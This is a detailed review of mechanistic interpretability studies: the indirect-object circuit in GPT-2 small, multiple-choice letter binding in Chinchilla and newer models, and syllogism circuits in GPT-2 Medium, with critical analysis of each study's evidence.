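Head 0.10 also attends from the second "John" to the first, but gives some weight to the words in between, so Wang and colleagues call it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head. It affects the answer through the keys of the S-inhibition heads. On random tokens, it did not stand out for attending to repeats. Wang and colleagues then found that on ordinary web text it mostly attended to the current token, but attended to the earlier occurrence when the current token was a repeated name.

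This head may have failed on the random sequences because it matches names but not arbitrary tokens, or because the repeats were too far apart. Wang and colleagues did not report a systematic comparison between names and other words, but they note that the head attends to repeats within a short range. Each token in the random sequences repeated after 100 positions, whereas the two "Johns" in the example sentence are only six positions apart. Repeating random tokens after six positions, and names after 100, would separate the two explanations.

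The head is in the first layer, so its only inputs are the embeddings of the tokens and their positions. A disruption in earlier layers therefore can't be the cause. If the head does treat names differently, the information that a token is a name must already be in that token's embedding.

Head 0.10 matters to the circuit. Removing it after heads 0.1 and 3.0 reduced the isolated circuit's logit difference from 1.66 to 0.60. Removing head 3.0 after the other two reduced the difference less, from 1.05 to 0.60. By this measure, head 0.10, which failed on random tokens, contributes more than head 3.0, which passed.

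### The name and its position

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John", wherever it appears, or away from the position of the first "John", whatever name is there. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues separate these two possibilities by running the model on the original sentences but taking the output of all four S-inhibition heads from changed versions. The table gives examples of the changes.

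| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Place of the repeated name | Name that repeats | Logit difference (Mary minus John) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | original | John | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | original | Mary | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | exchanged | John | −0.99 |
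| When Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | exchanged | unrelated | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | exchanged | Mary | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · N

P is 1 if the position is the original one and −1 if it is exchanged. N is 1 if the repeated name is the original one, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the other name. Position has more than twice the weight of the name, so when the two conflict, the position determines which name the model prefers.

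The S-inhibition heads therefore fail the "harmless patch" test for swapped names. Replacing Mary and John with Alice and Bob, one for one, lowers the original 3.55 by 1.10, or 31%. The duplicate-token and induction heads passed the same test. The name probably enters the signal later, when the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and can copy the name itself.

This is consistent with the claim that the circuit works for any pair of names. When the original sentence also contains Alice and Bob, the name signal refers to Bob, which is again the name to avoid. But the circuit carries the repeated name forward and uses it along with position.

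The position signal seems to encode a distance rather than a fixed place. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from sentences with longer openings, which moved both mentions of the repeated name later but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after).

### When both names repeat

The three-step procedure fails if both names occur twice, because it discards both. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect (3.64 and 0.4%), so the added length did not cause the drop.

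Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on such prompts as well as the full model. They wrote 200 prompts in which the right name occurs twice ("Mary was happy") and 200 in which it occurs three times ("Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench"). The logit differences were as follows:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
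|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When the right name occurred twice, the full model still rated it more likely than the other name about 89% of the time, which the three-step procedure can't explain. The original circuit did even better than the full model, and its faithfulness score was 259% when the right name occurred three times.

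Nainani and colleagues traced this excess to how researchers evaluate a circuit and called it "S2 hacking", after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads detect that both "Mary" and "John" are repeated. The circuit, however, includes only the connections into these heads from the second "John". Mean ablation overwrites the rest, including those from the second "Mary". The heads then detect only "John" as a repeat, so the circuit always avoids predicting it.

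The effect is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, the head attends about equally to the second mention of each name, but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 attend more to "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model usually still gets the answer right.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit again on the new prompts. Using path patching, they found the same 26 heads as in the original circuit and no others. To the original 110 connections they added 10 from the second "Mary", and 10 more from the third in prompts that had one. This brought the circuit's logit difference to just under 80% of the model's on both sets of prompts.

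They interpret this as strong evidence that the circuit generalises. It is good evidence that the model uses the same heads beyond the original templates, but the three-step description fails because it doesn't specify which of two repeated names to discard. A circuit that outperforms its model also can't account for the model's mistakes, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses such mistakes to test circuits.

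The model's choice seems to depend partly on the order of the names. Performance was better when the right name came first, and previous-token head 2.2 attended much more to whichever name came first, while head 4.11 attended to both similarly. On random tokens, both heads had looked like ordinary previous-token heads, so that test did not reveal head 2.2's bias toward the first name.

### Inputs on which the circuit departs from the model

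An average over many sentences can hide the ones on which a circuit fails. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases. They compared the circuit with the full model using the KL divergence, which covers every possible next token:

D = Σ p(t) · log [p(t) / q(t)], summed over all tokens t

Here p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean about 0.6%.

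The researchers ran the model on 1,000 test sentences, but replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from 1,000 sentences containing three unrelated names. In the main experiment, the replacement sentences could also mention a different object and place. A second experiment used a million pairs of sentences in which the object and place matched.

| Divergence between model and circuit | Object and place may differ | Object and place match |
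|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 8.83 |

According to the original account, the object and the place play no part in choosing the name, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider it fair to vary them. The large difference between the columns shows that components outside the circuit carry information about these words that affects the output. But the KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the choice between the two names.

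In one of the worst cases in the main experiment, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". The replacement activations came from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel then gives a drink, so "them" is a natural ending. "Them" was the circuit's top prediction in eight of the ten worst pairs. In these cases, the replacement seems to have removed information and also added a competing answer.

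The matched pairs are stronger evidence against the circuit. In all ten of the worst examples listed, the model predicted the right name and the circuit predicted the repeated one. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, Jacob gives someone a necklace, and the circuit predicted "Jacob" as the recipient. These would also count as errors under the logit difference.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst inputs often involved romantic objects, particularly "kiss" and "necklace". They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but respond to such words. Comparing the highest divergences for each object supported the pattern, although some other objects and combinations of object and place also did badly.

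The lists of worst cases support it less strongly. In the main experiment, all four pairs with "kiss" used the same test sentence, and four others involved a basketball. Seven of the ten matched examples involved a kiss or a necklace, but all ten contained the words "had a lot of fun at the", so the wording may contribute. The dataset had only eight objects, which leaves little basis for a claim about romance in general.

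These failures show that the 26 heads are an incomplete explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses a name. They don't show that the model itself depends on the object when it chooses, because the full model was right in every case listed. The result also depends on resampling ablation, which gave this circuit lower scores than mean ablation did in Miller and colleagues' comparison. The method doesn't make every circuit fail, though, since a circuit for completing year ranges with a later year kept the model's top answer in all ten of its worst cases in the main experiment.

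### Different circuits for the two name orders

Averaging can also combine sentences that the model handles differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs only one ordinary run of the model and no baseline prompt. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and looks for the earlier outputs that cause each head to attend where it does.

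Before scaling, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is

score = x_dᵀ · Ω · x_s

where x_d and x_s are the vectors at the position that attends and the position it attends to, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. ACC++ splits Ω into pairs of directions and splits each vector into the contributions of earlier components. It then removes contributions along single directions, starting with the most important, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Franco and colleagues call the removed contributions signals. They repeat the procedure on the heads that wrote them.

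To compare two prompts, they listed the connections in each circuit together with the directions used, and calculated the distance between the circuits as the share of the combined list found in only one of them. Two circuits with 100 entries each, 50 of them shared, would have a distance of 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. They then grouped the circuits by distance.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the right name comes first in the sentence ("Mary and John …, John gave", known as ABBA) or second ("John and Mary …, John gave", known as BABA). The 15 wordings made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more groups, which corresponded to the wording.

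GPT-2 small uses name mover 9.9 for both name orders, but the signals this head receives at the final "to" point in nearly opposing directions, in the sense that their cosine similarity is negative. In the BABA sentences, four heads write a signal at the right name, which Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair. In the ABBA sentences, the signals seem to reflect more general cues about parallel structure and repetition. Language models wrote these descriptions from text examples where each signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

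Wang and colleagues' experiments on position already suggested that the signals would differ. Exchanging the first two names turns an ABBA sentence into a BABA one, and S-inhibition output from a sentence in the other order made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A single mechanism that marks which of two positions to avoid would also produce different signals for the two orders, so the separate groups don't establish that GPT-2 small has two algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues note more generally that different-looking circuits can perform the same computation. Running each group's circuit on the other group's sentences would be a more direct test.

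Franco and colleagues also changed nearly all the words at once by translating the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, the circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language. The model reused components across languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare. For this model, the claim that the circuit ignores the words is more accurate for its heads than for the signals they exchange.

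### Heads with a wider role

A task without names makes it easier to judge whether the heads need them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found the indirect-object circuit again in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They then gave that model a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one object. Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for either task, 25 were important for both. Mostly the same mover heads copied the answer, whether it was a name or a colour. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the movers away from a repeated name, whereas the colour task used "content gatherer" heads to direct them towards the object in question. The inhibition heads were active on colours too, but their signal was not useful, and the model's accuracy was only 49.6%.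 Adjusting four heads so that this part of the circuit worked more as it does on names raised accuracy to 93.7%. The movers therefore copy an item from a list of options, not only names, at least in GPT-2 Medium.

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggested that they might hedge the model's prediction to reduce the training loss from mistakes. The same heads lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens, so their effect isn't limited to names. McDougall and colleagues (2023) described this behaviour more broadly as copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that other components are promoting and that already appears in the prompt. This would also fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the two heads opposed the right name less after the name movers were ablated, since there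 was then less copying to suppress. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found a negative head that attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. It lowers the logit of the wrong answer and was the most important head for the logit difference, so a head that suppresses copying can also help the model choose the right name.

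## Random answer letters in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question also requires a model to pick one item from a list, but the expected output is an arbitrary letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, produces the letter of the right option. They found attention heads that attend to the right letter, and suspected that these heads respond to an option's position in the list, regardless of its label. When they replaced A, B, C and D with other labels, this explanation held only in part, and they narrowed their claim.

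### Turning an answer into a letter

The questions came from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and covered six subjects on which Chinchilla does well. Each prompt contains a short introduction, the question, four options labelled (A) to (D), and the ending "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the second ability "multiple choice symbol binding", and Lieberum and colleagues studied only this part of the task.

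A model can identify some correct answers by their text but not by their letters. With five examples in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. It scored slightly higher, 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. It was also the only model to beat chance on synthetic questions that asked which option was identical to a given token.

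### The components that write the letter

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. For every head and MLP layer, Lieberum and colleagues calculated the direct contribution to the logits of the four letters:

net effect = contribution to the right letter − average contribution to A, B, C and D

Like the logit difference, this measure ignores components that raise all four letters equally. Over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. As a check, the researchers ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from another question (a resampling ablation). This recovered most of the model's performance on the second question. They found largely the same components on the synthetic questions, so this part of the circuit doesn't seem to depend on what the question is about.

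The heads fall into four rough groups, according to where they attend from the last position:

| Group | Attends to |
|---|---|
| Correct letter | the label of the right option |
| Uniform | all four labels about equally |
| Single letter | mostly one fixed label, whichever option is right |
| Amplification | the last few tokens, perhaps to strengthen information already there |

Single-letter heads depend on a particular label by definition. Most of the 13 MLP layers also contribute strongly only when one or two particular letters are correct, and otherwise have little effect or even a harmful one. A claim that the circuit ignores labels could therefore apply only to some of its parts, most likely the correct-letter heads. One of these, head 62 in layer 40, has the largest direct effect of any component.

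Correct-letter heads attend to the label "B" rather than the text of option B. A transformer of this kind passes information only forwards, and the label comes before the text, so the vector at the label can't encode whether option B is right. That information has to reach the head mainly through its query at the last position. Path patching showed that the queries depend on heads that Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, which attend from the last position to the end of the right option's text.

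When the researchers patched the 45 components one at a time, almost all of them had a negative total effect on questions where B was the right answer. The researchers could not explain this, but suspected that backup behaviour was distorting the measurements.

### Reducing the heads to three dimensions

To find out what the correct-letter heads match on, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries from the last position and keys from the labels on 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average and its deviation from the average, so that the dot product behind the attention weights has four terms:

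q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The terms containing the average key k̄ are the same for all four labels, so they can't favour one of them. The term q̄ · δk could in principle favour one, but only δq · δk carried significant information about which label was right.

They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the deviations of the queries and keys together. The first three directions captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variance. Restricting the heads to these directions did not substantially change their direct effect on the logits. They also computed attention patterns from one question's queries and keys and inserted them into a run on another question. The three-dimensional queries and keys worked as well as the full ones.

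In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer cluster, less cleanly, in the direction of the matching key. This description of the heads is much simpler, but the fact that three dimensions are enough is not evidence of a list-position feature, since any four points fit into three dimensions once their mean is subtracted. A corner could stand for "second item" or for "the letter B". B is always the second item in ordinary questions, so testing more of them would not show which is correct.

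### What happened with other labels

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work the same way with other labels. To test this, they changed the prompts in several ways and repeated the attention patching, using the directions they had found on prompts labelled A to D.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separators | full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | no significant difference |
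| Introduction | removed | no significant difference |
| Random capitals | O, E, B, P | one third to one half of the loss recovered |
| Digits | 1, 2, 3, 4 | model does the task poorly, heads seem not to contribute |

The separators and the introduction are not labels, so those two results show only that the heads still work when the format changes. Replacing the labels with random capitals tests the hypothesis more directly, and the results only partly supported it. The researchers' pseudocode for the heads treats the keys as item numbers, a description they concluded is correct only "to a first approximation". They also tried random capitals in alphabetical order, such as M, N, O, P, but their discussion does not compare these with scrambled ones. That comparison would help show whether the unfamiliar letters or their unfamiliar order caused the difficulty.

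The researchers restricted only the queries and keys, because a three-dimensional version of the values worked poorly with new labels. That poor performance does not count against the hypothesis, because a copying head's output has to change with the label.

The partial failure also concerns only the three directions that the researchers had fitted to A, B, C and D. The full heads might use other directions for O, E, B and P and still attend to the right label. Researchers could find out whether the heads have a second code for unfamiliar labels by fitting new directions to prompts with random capitals and then testing those directions on A to D.

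### Similar directions, smaller vectors

With new labels, the deviations of the keys and queries still pointed in roughly the same directions as before. For head 62 in layer 40, the cosine similarity to the original key directions was usually very high for keys and mostly above 0.6 for queries. But the vectors were shorter along those directions for random capitals, and shorter still for digits. Lieberum and colleagues thought this difference in length best separated the prompts where the patch worked well from those where it didn't.

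Shorter vectors weaken a head's preference even if they point in exactly the right direction. Suppose that the four keys form a regular tetrahedron and that the query points straight at the right one. If its dot product with the right key is s, its dot product with each of the others is −s/3. The right label's share of the attention on the four labels is then

share = 1 / (1 + 3 · e^(−4s/3))

If s is 3, an invented value, the right label gets 95% of the attention. If the query and the keys both shrink to half their length, s falls to 0.75 and the share to 48%. At a quarter of their length, the share is 30%, barely above an even split. The head would still rank the labels correctly but would promote the right letter only slightly more than the wrong ones.

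### Competing explanations

The heads may match partly on the letter itself. A key at "B" could combine "second item" with "the letter B", and a replacement label would lose the information about the letter. Alternatively, the heads may use only the place in the list but detect it less clearly when the labels are unusual. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the training text probably contained many lists labelled A, B, C, D and far fewer labelled X, P, B, G. Either explanation could produce shorter vectors in similar directions, so we can't tell from the geometry which is correct.

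A better test would shuffle the familiar letters. If the options are labeled C, A, D, B and the second one is correct, a head that matches on position should attend to "A", while a head that matches on the letter that usually comes second should attend to "B".

The heads might also use a label's position in the whole prompt, with a query equivalent to "attend to token 110". The patching experiments partly rule this out. The two questions in each pair had different lengths, so their labels were at different positions, but attention computed from one question still worked in the other. Keys from different prompts also formed tight clusters, which would be unexpected if they mainly encoded position in the prompt.

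Finally, a label's key could record whether an earlier option was right. The researchers consider this plausible for at least one head. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* later found some support for this in Llama-3.2-3B, where the vectors at a given label separated according to whether the option before it was right. A head that used this information could ignore the labels completely without having a feature for the Nth item.

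### Why the digits say little about the heads

Chinchilla did poorly with digits even without patching, so patching had little performance to recover. The heads could therefore seem unimportant because another part of the model had already failed. For example, if the content gatherers had not identified the right option, the correct-letter heads would have had nothing to match, even if they could handle digits well.

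The researchers noticed informally that the values at the digits seemed intact while the attention there was near zero, which suggests that the QK circuit failed rather than the OV circuit. But near-zero attention to every label is a different error from attending to the wrong label. The heads may not have recognised the digits as labels, and the researchers think recognising labels is the role of the average query. Checking whether the content gatherers still attend to the right option in prompts with digits could help narrow down the cause.

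Replacing the letters with digits required other changes, so it was not a one-for-one swap. Chinchilla's tokenizer would have turned "(1)" into a single token, so the researchers wrote the labels as "1:" instead. They also changed the end of the prompt and counted several forms of each answer, including number words such as "one".

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that process images and text. They gave each model the same questions in 48 formats, with different labels, punctuation and separators. Some tokenizers merge a label with its punctuation, turning "(A", for example, into a single token, so "A" is not a separate token. Models with these tokenizers were often less accurate in the formats where this happened. Accuracy varied least for Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always kept the label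 separate. Anyone running a relabelling test should therefore check the tokens as well as the characters.

### The detour through A, B, C and D

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, avoided the problem with Chinchilla's digits by selecting models that could do the task with several sets of labels. The three models, one each from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All did well above chance with A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. The main prompts included three worked examples with the same labels as the question, whereas the prompts in the Chinchilla analysis had none. The examples may have made unfamiliar labels easier.

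The researchers converted the vector at the last position into logits after each layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. When the answers were labeled with the random letters Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though none of these was a label in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. When the labels were digits, the models did not go through this early A/B/C/D stage.

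Patching the vector at the last position in the Olmo model gave similar results. When both prompts used the labels A to D but had the right answer in different places, patching at layer 24 had a decisive effect on the model's answer. When the prompts used different labels, patching clearly switched the answer to the new label only from layer 29 onward, even for digits with the right answer in the same place in both prompts. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position.

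This could explain the detour. If the model represents "second item" in much the same way as "B", converting an intermediate vector into logits will favour "B" before later layers look up the actual label. It would also fit the mixture of position and letter information in Chinchilla. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show what goes wrong when an unfamiliar label causes an error.

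### Separating the place from the letter

Patching can test directly whether a model represents the position of the right option separately from its letter. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses counterfactual prompts that change the position of the right answer, the letters, or both. Suppose the original question has options labelled A to D, and the last is right. In the counterfactual, the options are labelled Q, Z, R and X, and the second is right. If a patch transfers only the position, the model should answer "B", the second label in the original. If it transfers the letter, the model should answer "Z".

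The benchmark reports how often the model gave the predicted answer, in the layer where each method worked best:

| What the patch should transfer | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, trained subspace | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Place, whole vector | 77% | 68% | 99% |
| Letter, trained subspace | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| Letter, whole vector | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Liu and Chen showed that distributed alignment search, the method used to train the subspace, can succeed by the wrong mechanism. But inserting the whole vector requires no training, and it still transferred the place in most cases. The scores also average over several sets of prompts. In the set where only the letters differ, transferring the place should leave the original answer unchanged, so a patch that did nothing would also pass. Even so, the results are good evidence that these models represent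 the place of the right option before they retrieve its letter.

Other heads may be less sensitive to labels than the ones in Chinchilla. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) report "select-and-copy" heads in 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and describe them as invariant to label symbols. They score each option by the dot product of the head's query at the last position and its key at the line break after the option's text. This score leaves out positional encoding, so it isn't the head's actual attention, and the option with the highest score may not receive the most attention. An invariant score would therefore not establish "same attention". The keys are taken from the end of each option's text, where Chinchilla's content gatherers attend, so these heads are better evidence about how a model selects an option than about how it finds the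 letter.

### Familiar letters in the wrong order

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* applies the shuffled-letter test to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's vectors, to identify the winning option on ordinary questions. They then assigned the letters at random, kept the options in the same order, and used the probes without retraining them.

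Immediately after the last option, probes in the middle layers could identify the position of the right option but not its new letter. At the end of "Answer: (", probes in the late layers could identify the letter but no longer the position. This order matches the one Mueller and colleagues assumed. However, patching the directions used by the probes had a negligible effect after the last option and a large effect only at the final "(". The position can therefore be read from the vectors after the last option, but this experiment doesn't show that it controls the answer.

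Another probe detected, at the line break after each option, whether that option was right. The researchers swapped the letters of two options and copied only this signal from the original prompt. Copying it recovered 87% of the lost logit for the original answer in Llama and 45% in Qwen when they matched the options by letter, but almost nothing when they matched them by text. They conclude that the signal is tied to the letter.

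A mark that means "this option is right", regardless of the option's letter, would produce the same result. Matching by text puts the mark on an option that already has it, so nothing changes. Matching by letter moves the mark to the other option, so the model gives that option's letter, which is the original answer.

The two models differed most at the labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors still mainly reflected the order of the options when the letters were shuffled. In Qwen3-8B, shuffling substantially changed the arrangement of the vectors, which suggests that they mix an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet. The mixture that Lieberum and colleagues suspected in Chinchilla may therefore be strong in some newer models and weak in others.

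## Letters against real words in syllogisms

In the multiple-choice experiments, researchers replaced letters with other letters or with digits. Replacing them with real words is a bigger change, because it also brings in what the model has learned about the world. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found a circuit in GPT-2 Medium that completes syllogisms written with letters, then tested it on real words. They concluded that the model has learned a content-independent mechanism, but that world knowledge contaminates it. Their tests support a narrower claim, that the circuit works for letters and digits and that its heads also matter for words.

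A syllogism links two terms through a third. In "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C", B is the middle term and A is the subject. The argument is valid whatever the terms mean. "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond" is valid even though its conclusion is false.

### Scoring C against B

Kim and colleagues end the prompt just before the last term, so that the model has to supply C. They measure

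logit difference = logit(C) − logit(B)

and count the model as correct when this is above zero. B is the natural competitor because the prompt has already stated "All A are B". A model that only repeated the first premise would answer B.

They used 90 prompts of each kind. For the letter prompts, they drew three capitals at random and arranged each triple in six ways, so the model can't get the answer from alphabetical order. For the word prompts, they chained statements from a database of common knowledge, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal", using only words that are one token long. One set of word prompts has true premises and the other has false ones. They chose GPT-2 Medium because it was more than twice as accurate as the smallest GPT-2 model.

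### Two corruptions for two questions

To find the circuit, Kim and colleagues corrupted the letter prompts in two ways.

| Prompt | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are | |
| Middle-term corruption | All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are | B no longer links the premises, so C no longer follows |
| All-term corruption | All E are F. All F are G. Therefore, all E are | every letter, but not the pattern |

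In both cases, they patched activations from the original prompt into the corrupted one and measured how much the difference between the original C and B changed. Middle-term corruption changes the structure, so it reveals components that depend on the repetition of B. All-term corruption changes only the content. Since neither B nor C appears in the corrupted prompt, a patched activation changes the difference only if it carries information about those letters. It raises the difference if it promotes C or suppresses B, and lowers it if it promotes B.

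### Four stages in GPT-2 Medium

Together, the two corruptions led to an account with four stages:

1. **Early bias towards B.** At the last token, early heads such as 9.9 and 12.1 attend strongly to the first B. They behave like induction heads that match two tokens, "A are", and promote the token that followed them in the first premise.
2. **Detection of the repeat.** At the second B, induction heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 attend to the token after the first B. Path patching showed that head 11.10 depends on them.
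3. **Suppression of B.** At C in the second premise, head 11.10 attends more to the second B than to any other position, with an average weight of 0.15. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of the letter it attends to.
4. **Transfer of C.** Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 appear to copy C to the last token, like the name movers in the indirect-object circuit, while head 19.1 appears to suppress B. The prediction shifts from B to C.

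Kim and colleagues describe this as internal error correction, because the later stages undo the early bias. To see what head 11.10 writes, they multiplied its OV matrix by the model's input and output embeddings for the 26 capital letters. The head lowered the score of almost exactly the letter it read. The calculation doesn't use the vectors that reach layer 11 or cover words, so it is good evidence of suppression only for letters.

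They then mean-ablated the circuit's heads one after another, from later layers to earlier ones, and the logit difference fell steadily. When they kept the circuit and ablated all the other heads, the logit difference returned to the full model's level. The circuit is therefore both necessary and sufficient for syllogisms written with letters, by these tests.

### From letters to digits and words

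Kim and colleagues repeated the ablations with other prompts. They replaced the letters with numbers, reworded "All … are" as "Each … is", and finally used the two sets of real words.

| Prompts | Is the circuit necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | yes | yes |
| Numbers | yes | yes |
| Letters, reworded quantifiers | yes | yes |
| Words, true premises | yes | performance largely recovers |
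| Words, false premises | yes | no |

The result for numbers differs from the one for Chinchilla, whose answer-letter heads seemed not to contribute when the options were labelled with digits. But numbers and letters are both common placeholders in textbooks and lists, so a circuit specialised in placeholders would also pass this test.

The results with words are harder to interpret. On false premises, the circuit did worse than the full model. Kim and colleagues suggest that belief biases in other heads explain this, but if those heads only added bias, removing them should help. In the example about pilots, general knowledge favours "people" (B) over "blond" (C), so a circuit isolated from that knowledge should prefer C at least as strongly as the full model does. Some of the ablated heads must therefore have been helping the model reach the valid conclusion. They may help it process words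 in general, or they may belong to a separate mechanism that the letter prompts don't reveal.

The circuit's necessity for words is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the circuit contains induction and copying heads, which many tasks need. Ablating these heads could damage performance on word syllogisms even if the model solved the syllogisms by different steps. A comparison with ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers, like Crosbie and Shutova's, would show how specific the damage is.

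### Changing the irrelevant subject

The choice between B and C should not depend on the subject. If "All humans are mortal" and "All X are humans", then all X are mortal, whatever X is. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the subject, kept the other terms, and measured how far the logit difference fell. It fell by an average of 0.66 (±1.27) in syllogisms with real words and 0.00 (±0.64) in those with letters. They describe the fall with words as a 300% change from the baseline.

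The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it is. If the baseline is the logit difference before the change, it was only about 0.66 / 3.00 = 0.22, which makes C about 1.25 times as probable as B. With a baseline of 2, the same fall would have been 33%. But the baseline is small enough that the new subject changes the model's average preference from C (0.22) to B (−0.44).

The spread (1.27) is about twice the average effect (0.66). If the spread is a standard deviation over 90 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 1.27 / √90, or about 0.13, and the average effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The prompts aren't fully independent, though, because some terms recur. But if the changes were normally distributed, the new subject would have raised the logit difference on about 30% of the word prompts.

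The same reasoning applies to the letters. An average of zero with a spread of 0.64 means that rises and falls cancelled out. Under the same assumption, a new letter would typically move the difference by about half a logit in either direction. So the difference doesn't drop on average with the letter prompts, but this doesn't show that the model ignores which letter is the subject.

The result with real words is also hard to interpret as evidence about the circuit. The model could lose confidence because replacing "men" in a true syllogism can make the first premise false, or because it removes any direct association between "men" and "mortal". The test also compares the whole model's output on two prompts, so it does not show which heads, if any, depend on the subject. One could test head 11.10 by patching its output from the prompt with the new subject into the run on the original prompt.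 If the patch had no effect but changing the subject in the prompt did, the subject would be influencing the answer by some other route.

### Fifteen forms and other models

The main form, which has the medieval name Barbara, is one of 15 that are valid whatever the terms are. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all 15.

| Forms | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient | Average favours C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
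| Datisi, Disamis, Dimaris, Barbara | 67–84% | yes | yes | yes |
| Celarent, Fresison, Ferison | 53–59% | yes | no | yes |
| Darii | 43% | yes | yes | no |
| Bocardo, Ferio | 18–22% | yes | no | no |
| Baroco, Camenes, Festino, Cesare, Camestres | 4–24% | no | no | no |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model is at least 60% accurate. Only four forms reach that level, and none contains a negation. On Barbara, the form they used to find the circuit, the model is 67% accurate, while choosing between B and C at random would give 50%. The model preferred B on about a third of the Barbara prompts, and the four stages don't explain why suppression was too weak on those.

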